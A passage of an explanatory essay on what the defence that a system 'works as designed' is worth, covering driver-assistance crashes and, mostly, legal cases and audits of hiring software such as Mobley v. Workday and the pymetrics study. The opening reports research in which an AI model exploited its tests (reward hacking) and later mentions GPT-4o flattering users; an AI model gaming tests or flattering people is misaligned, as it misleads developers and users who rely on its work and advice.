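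Their most surprising remedy was to change the training instructions to permit the tricks. The model still exploited the tests almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the model no longer learning to associate the tricks with wrongdoing. Since they had supplied the tricks themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens unprompted. But it does mean a developer can't judge a faulty reward only by the harm it does in the task it was written for.

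### Whose specification?

Safety researchers usually assume that the developer wanted the right thing and failed to specify it. That is reasonable for the boat and for the Mars Polar Lander, which nobody at NASA wanted to crash. The assumption also lets investigators ask what the specification omitted without first proving that anyone acted badly, and it may make companies more willing to talk to them. OpenAI would probably have been much less frank in its account if it had been answering an accusation.

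Fairness researchers also ask whose goal the specification represents, since an objective can serve the operator at other people's expense.

Applied to driver assistance, their approach brings in people who were missing from the Florida case. Brown had chosen to use Autopilot and was the one who died. The NTSB (2026) investigated two American crashes from 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise, a hands-free system, ran into stationary cars. Both Ford drivers had minor injuries, and the three people who died were in other cars. They had not bought the system, enjoyed its convenience or agreed to any warning about it. Ford noted afterwards that the NTSB had found no defect in how BlueCruise functioned, according to CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*. Even if that is so, neither that finding nor a better description of what Ford's customers want can settle how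 much risk a manufacturer may impose on strangers so that its customers can take their hands off the wheel.

The GPT-4o update raises a similar issue. A thumbs-up records what one person liked at one moment, not what she thinks a month after investing in the restaurant or what her family thinks. People who never press the buttons have no influence on that signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a single default personality can't suit everyone. Somebody therefore has to decide whose preferences count most, even if the reward signal becomes more accurate.

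Safety and fairness researchers could usefully ask each other's questions. An ISO-style hazard analysis of Impact Pro before its release might well have shown that hospitals would treat a forecast of cost as a measure of need. It would have helped less with Facebook's job ads, since Meta already knows about the skew.

### No specification is complete

A serious objection to all this is that a car on a public road, or a chatbot that anyone can ask about anything, will meet situations that nobody listed. After any accident, an investigator can find a requirement that would have prevented it and call its absence a specification failure. If that is always possible, the diagnosis explains very little, and blaming developers for the omission is unfair.

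Better proxies don't remove the difficulty. BlueCruise watches the driver with a camera, broadly what the NTSB had recommended in 2017 in place of the wheel sensor. The board found that it let some glances away from the road go unnoticed and could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in front of it. The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that some complex systems will inevitably have accidents, and that the most dangerous ones should not exist. *Beyond Normal Accidents* calls this "overly pessimistic", on the ground that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups, which makes a system more complicated. (Ariane 5's backup computer, which failed in the same way as the main one, rather supports him on that point.)

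Nobody can foresee everything, but this objection covers fewer cases than it seems to. Tesla's engineers had foreseen drivers falling asleep, and the lander's engineers knew about the false signal, so neither omission was a failure of foresight. A fair test is whether the developer knew, or could have found out at reasonable expense, what the specification left out.

For the rest, the usual reply is that developers have to monitor the system after release and be able to change it. ISO's 2022 standard added a section on monitoring cars in use and resolving the problems that emerge. OpenAI likewise concludes that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use helps to find what they miss. It finished rolling out its update on a Friday. By Sunday it had seen that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. Tesla tightened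 its warnings a few months after Brown's death, but the recall came seven and a half years after it.

Relying on monitoring means the public encounters hazards before the developer does. That is tolerable when a chatbot flatters users for a few days, though perhaps not for everyone who took the flattery seriously, and it is much less tolerable with a car. Monitoring also works only if somebody records the harm. American rules don't require systems like BlueCruise to record data in a crash, and the NTSB found that manufacturers therefore often lack the information they are supposed to report to NHTSA. NBC News counted the 43 videos of sleeping Tesla drivers, and Krishnamoorthi had to write to the transport secretary to ask whether NHTSA was aware of them.

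## Hiring software in court: what the defence is worth in law

When a system meets its specification and still does harm, an engineer can ask what the specification should have been, but a court only decides whether somebody broke a particular law. The value of the works-as-designed defence therefore depends on which law is at issue.

The leading American case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. According to the plaintiffs' figures, jobseekers sent over 356 million applications through its recruiting platform in 2024 (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

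### More than a hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises his complaint. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job that closely matched the one he was already doing for the same company as a contractor.

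Mobley sued in February 2023, and other applicants have since joined him. They challenge three features, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider again. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its software on data about employers' existing staff, so that it would recommend similar applicants to a company with a mostly young, White workforce. Workday denies this. Even without data on race or age, the software could infer both from details such as Morehouse and the 1995 graduation date on Mobley's CV.

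Workday told Fortune that its tools assess only the qualifications in an application and compare them with those the employer asked for. It added that customers "maintain full control and human oversight of their hiring process". In a court filing of November 2026, it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

The point about qualifications is weaker than it sounds. An employer might ask for five unbroken years of experience, which people who have been seriously ill are less likely to have. Software that accurately compares CVs with that requirement will put them at the same disadvantage. Workday can reply that the employer chose the requirement, so much depends on whether the law accepts that as a defence for a vendor.

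### When a vendor answers for its customers

The federal laws against discrimination at work apply to employers, their agents and employment agencies. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, as Law and the Workplace (2024) reports, but she let him try again. In July she accepted a different argument, that Workday may be an agent of employers, and liable in its own right, if they hand over the work of rejecting applicants to its software.

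Lin contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet. An employer could use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and delete everyone over forty, but the spreadsheet's maker would not be responsible, because a spreadsheet is not "participating in the determination of which employees to hire". Workday's tools allegedly recommend some applicants and reject others, as a personnel department does.

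She had also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who went to a historically Black college, without telling the employers who buy it. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were exempt as well, nobody would be liable. This is a good answer to vendors who say the customer chose the goal, because a customer can't choose what it doesn't know about.

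Lin did dismiss the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. Mobley had argued that the company knew about its tools' effects, but under the precedents that bind her court, knowing that a policy harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. That left disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage and requires no proof of motive.

### What the judge has decided so far

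The later rulings have mostly settled who may sue Workday and under which laws.

| Date | What Lin decided | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | A vendor can be liable as its customers' agent | Whether Workday's tools reject anybody |
| May 2025 | Applicants over forty may join the age claim as a group | Whether their cases are similar enough to try together |
| March 2026 | The federal age discrimination law protects job applicants from disparate impact | Whether higher courts will agree, since two federal appeal courts elsewhere do not |
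| June 2026 | California's law can apply even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere | Whether Workday broke it |

The ruling of May 2025 was only preliminary, and plaintiffs don't have to show much at that stage (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). Workday had argued that employers decide whether to switch on its AI features, according to the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Lin replied that the group already included only people whose applications went through those features. She said the question of whether the system disadvantages older applicants was "susceptible to common proof", as quoted in MLex's *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status* (2025).

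In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument, described in HR Dive, that the age law gives this protection to employees but not to applicants. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the June ruling also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. Workday said that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else."

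More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September the plaintiffs also asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, arguing that for most of its members there is "no evidence" that the software scored them. Workday also said the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data they obtained don't include it.

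Workday argues that the people who joined the case report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason not to treat many rejections as proof that software caused them. But it doesn't clear the software, because people who join a lawsuit about being rejected will report rejections from both groups of employers. A better test would compare, by age, the applicants whom the features scored highly with those they didn't, but those records belong to Workday and its customers.

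Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage anyone.

### The disparate impact test

The doctrine comes from the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and two aptitude tests for its better jobs. This kept out far more Black workers than White ones, although White employees hired before the rule did the same jobs well without a diploma. The Court held that Congress was concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Congress wrote the doctrine into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

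Suppose a hotel chain uses software to decide which applicants to interview for receptionist jobs. The engineers trained it to predict who will stay for at least a year, and it does that well. It also marks people down for gaps in their employment, which women are more likely to have.

| Invented figures | Original software | Same software, ignoring gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Men recommended | 60% | 58% |
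| Women recommended | 42% | 52% |
| Women's rate divided by men's | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Recommended recruits who stay a year | 80% | 79% |

A woman who sues has to start by showing a significant disparity and the practice that causes it. Federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The ratio of the two rates is the impact ratio, and here it is only 0.70. The gap also has to be too large to put down to chance. If s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants and p the selection rate for everybody together, statisticians calculate

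z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

and usually treat anything beyond 1.96 in either direction as significant. With 500 men and 500 women, z is 5.7. With 50 of each it is only 1.8, and the same percentages might be luck.

Saying that its software works as designed doesn't help the hotel at this stage, because the design produced the gap. A more accurate version might widen it.

The hotel then has to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The defence can help here. If the share of receptionists who stayed for a year rose from 65 to 80 per cent after the chain bought the software, that is good evidence that the software predicts what the engineers built it to predict. The hotel still has to persuade the court that staying a year matters for this job. Showing only that the software ranks people according to its settings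 would verify the program, but would not validate it as a way to choose receptionists.

Even then the woman can win if she shows that another practice would serve the hotel's purpose with less disparity and the hotel refuses to adopt it. The right-hand column shows such a practice, which lowers retention by one percentage point and nearly eliminates the gap. The hotel can't rebut this by saying that the original software works as designed, because her complaint is that a different design would have worked about as well. Optum's engineers produced the same kind of evidence when they changed their model's target.

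In practice, an applicant will find it hard to identify an alternative. She can't retrain software she has never seen, so she first has to get the data and the model from a company that has good reason to resist.

Age claims are different. Since 2005 the Supreme Court has let employers defend an age disparity if they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if they can't show that no better alternative existed. Workday's critics have made the most progress on their age claim, but a works-as-designed defence would also succeed most easily there.

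European law reaches a similar result with a different test. An employer accused of indirect discrimination can justify the practice objectively by proving that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. To prove necessity, the employer has to show that nothing less harmful would have achieved the aim, whereas in the American test the applicant has to find the less harmful alternative.

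An Italian court applied the European rule to software in December 2020. The food delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders in Bologna partly by whether they turned up for the shifts they had booked, and the best-ranked riders got first choice of later shifts. Riders who didn't cancel in time fell in the ranking whatever the reason, so those who were ill or on strike were treated the same as those who had stayed in bed. The court held that the ranking was discriminatory because it ignored these reasons, even though the same rule applied to everyone. The Dutch and French rulings against Meta rest on the same concept of indirect discrimination.

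### Washington withdraws

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. The order's main argument is that the doctrine pushes employers into hiring by race to keep their workforces racially balanced. This can happen. In 2004 the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost no Black candidates had scored high enough, and the Supreme Court later ruled for the candidates who had lost their promotions. But the hotel in the example can close most of the gap between men and women without considering anyone's sex, by ignoring breaks in employment for all applicants.

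The order deprived plaintiffs in cases like Mobley's of support from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which had backed him in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the hiring-algorithm guidance the agency cited in his favour has since been deleted. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested on disparate impact alone.

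Federal agencies can still pursue intentional discrimination. In 2023 the EEOC settled with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that the software did this using only dates of birth, without artificial intelligence. If the company had argued that the software worked as designed, it would have been admitting intentional discrimination. Software that learns to favour younger people without being programmed to is harder to challenge in law, and the federal government has now largely stopped pursuing such cases.

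An executive order can't repeal a statute, though, so applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves. State law gives them further options. Lin's June ruling may let people who have never been to California use its law, because Workday has its headquarters there. Since January 2026 Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Connecticut went further on 1 October by barring employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Employers there presumably can't blame the software, but can still argue that a requirement is necessary for the job.

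In January 2026 a group of applicants sued Eightfold AI, another hiring platform, alleging that its rankings are a form of credit report (CPA Practice Advisor, *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*). If they are, Eightfold would have to let people see the data about them and dispute mistakes. The applicants could win without showing that the rankings were unfair to any group.

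### How a tool can pass an audit and fail the test

Employers and vendors often answer doubts about bias with an audit. Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring software to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by race and sex each year, and to publish them. The law sets no pass mark. It also doesn't cover age, so the required audit wouldn't test the age claim, which is the most advanced in the Workday case. Mills adds that a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

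Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a more basic problem with adding up the figures. They obtained records from pymetrics, a hiring vendor also mentioned in Mobley's complaint, covering 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current staff in the role from people picked at random from its own database. It then recommends anyone who scores above 0.5.

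The target is therefore how closely applicants resemble people who already have the job. This resemblance may be a reasonable proxy for being good at the job, but the study had no data on how well recruits performed.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of White applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had reported a similar result. The ratio was above 0.8, so it gave no cause for investigation under the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position separately, as federal guidelines do for an ordinary employer. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the hundreds of positions tested.

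| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with an adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the highest rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain the contradiction. Invented numbers show how it works.

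| Invented figures | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 700 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.86 |
| Finance | 300 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,100 of 2,000 | 0.91 |

An auditor who sees only the bottom row would find no problem, even though a Black applicant for a finance job has little more than half the chance of a White applicant. New York's official example of how to calculate the ratios appears to merge the data in this way, even across employers.

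The vendor tries to remove such gaps from every model it builds, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that it had constrained seven of the models during training. But a model can keep the gap within a limit in its training data and still exceed that limit among later applicants. The study didn't test whether this happened.

The study's figures show a disparity but don't prove that anyone broke the law, because Bommasani and colleagues had no way to judge whether the models were job-related or whether a less discriminatory version existed. Only about 40 per cent of applicants had stated their race. The researchers also assumed that "not recommended" meant rejected, which is reasonable when each position drew an average of 2,400 applications.

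The researchers also found a harm in the same data that discrimination law mostly doesn't cover. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none. The average rejection rate was 41.8 per cent, so if the ten decisions were independent at that rate, only about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected every time. A more careful baseline, which uses each position's own rejection rate, also predicted fewer such cases than the researchers found. An earlier experiment sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms that had no single vendor in common. There, such runs of rejection occurred about as often as chance predicts.

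Pymetrics stores a person's game results for 330 days and reuses them for each new application, so one poor performance can hurt someone's applications for most of a year, even though each employer may think it is giving them a fresh chance. People harmed this way have no disparate impact claim unless they disproportionately belong to a protected group.

### A defect in the design

If software injures someone instead of rejecting them, the injured person can use product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods. American courts distinguish a manufacturing defect, where the product departs from its intended design, from a design defect, where the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. A ladder with a cracked rung has a manufacturing defect, while a ladder model that tips over when someone stands on the top rung has a design defect. The maker can answer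 a claim of a manufacturing defect by showing that the ladder matches the drawings, but the same evidence would strengthen a claim of a design defect.

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows the difference. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he accepted that he was at fault.

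Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claim that the car had a manufacturing defect, but she let a jury consider whether the design was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for and did too little to keep them attentive, much as the NTSB had said about the 2016 Florida crash. Tesla replied that no car of the time could have prevented the accident and that the driver alone was to blame.

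On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and McGee two-thirds. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owes about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The jury's split of liability between McGee and Tesla is a sensible way to deal with the argument that a person was in charge. McGee's inattention reduced Tesla's share of the damages but did not eliminate it, because a manufacturer has to design for the ways people can be expected to use its product. The verdict covers only one crash, so it does not establish that Autopilot is dangerous in general, and jurors might have been more forgiving if the victim had been the driver.

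### New European rules on products and purposes

Europe's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly defines software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a court must take account of reasonably foreseeable use and any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. Meeting the manufacturer's own specification is no defence. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is close to the test that seems fair for engineers' omissions.

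The directive also tackles the problem that has slowed Mobley's case, which is that the company holds the evidence. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose it, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. This is little use to jobseekers, though, because the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. Its preamble states that discrimination does not by itself create liability. A woman passed over by hiring software would therefore have to rely on equality law.

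The EU's AI Act covers her more directly, because it classes hiring software as high-risk. It also addresses the argument that a vendor never meant its product for the disputed use. A provider must assess the risks of both a system's "intended purpose" and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines intended purpose to include what the provider writes in its sales material as well as in the instructions. Under a rule like that, Optum's product page would have counted against its complaint of "incorrect use".

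A provider can still influence its own duties by describing its system's purpose narrowly, so regulators will have to compare that description with how customers actually use the system. The obligations for hiring systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postpones them to 2 December 2027.

### The Apple Card inquiry

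Sometimes the operator is right. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that he had got twenty times his wife's credit limit on Apple's new credit card, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. According to Hansson, customer service staff could say only that it was "just the algorithm". Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, said it didn't take sex into account.

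That statement alone would have settled very little, since Optum's model didn't use race either. New York's Department of Financial Services therefore examined the bank's records on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state, along with its lending policy and the individual complaints. In March 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination against women, whether deliberate or through disparate impact. The bank could explain each disputed decision by factors such as income, debts and missed payments.

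The department explained the couples' cases by saying that sharing money is not the same as sharing a credit history. A wife who has always used a second card on her husband's account may have little borrowing in her own name, so a lender may treat her as a new borrower. Goldman Sachs was allowed to assess her separately and, according to the records, assessed men with similar histories in the same way.

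It may be a pity that credit scoring gives so little weight to how couples actually run their finances, and the department acknowledged that the use of credit scores deserved a wider debate. But that is a criticism of the whole lending industry and its legislators, and it doesn't support a case against this bank. The inquiry did fault Apple and Goldman Sachs for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, because applicants couldn't find out why they had been given a low limit or get a prompt review. Both companies made changes, and in April 2021 Apple announced that couples would be able to share an account and build a credit history together.
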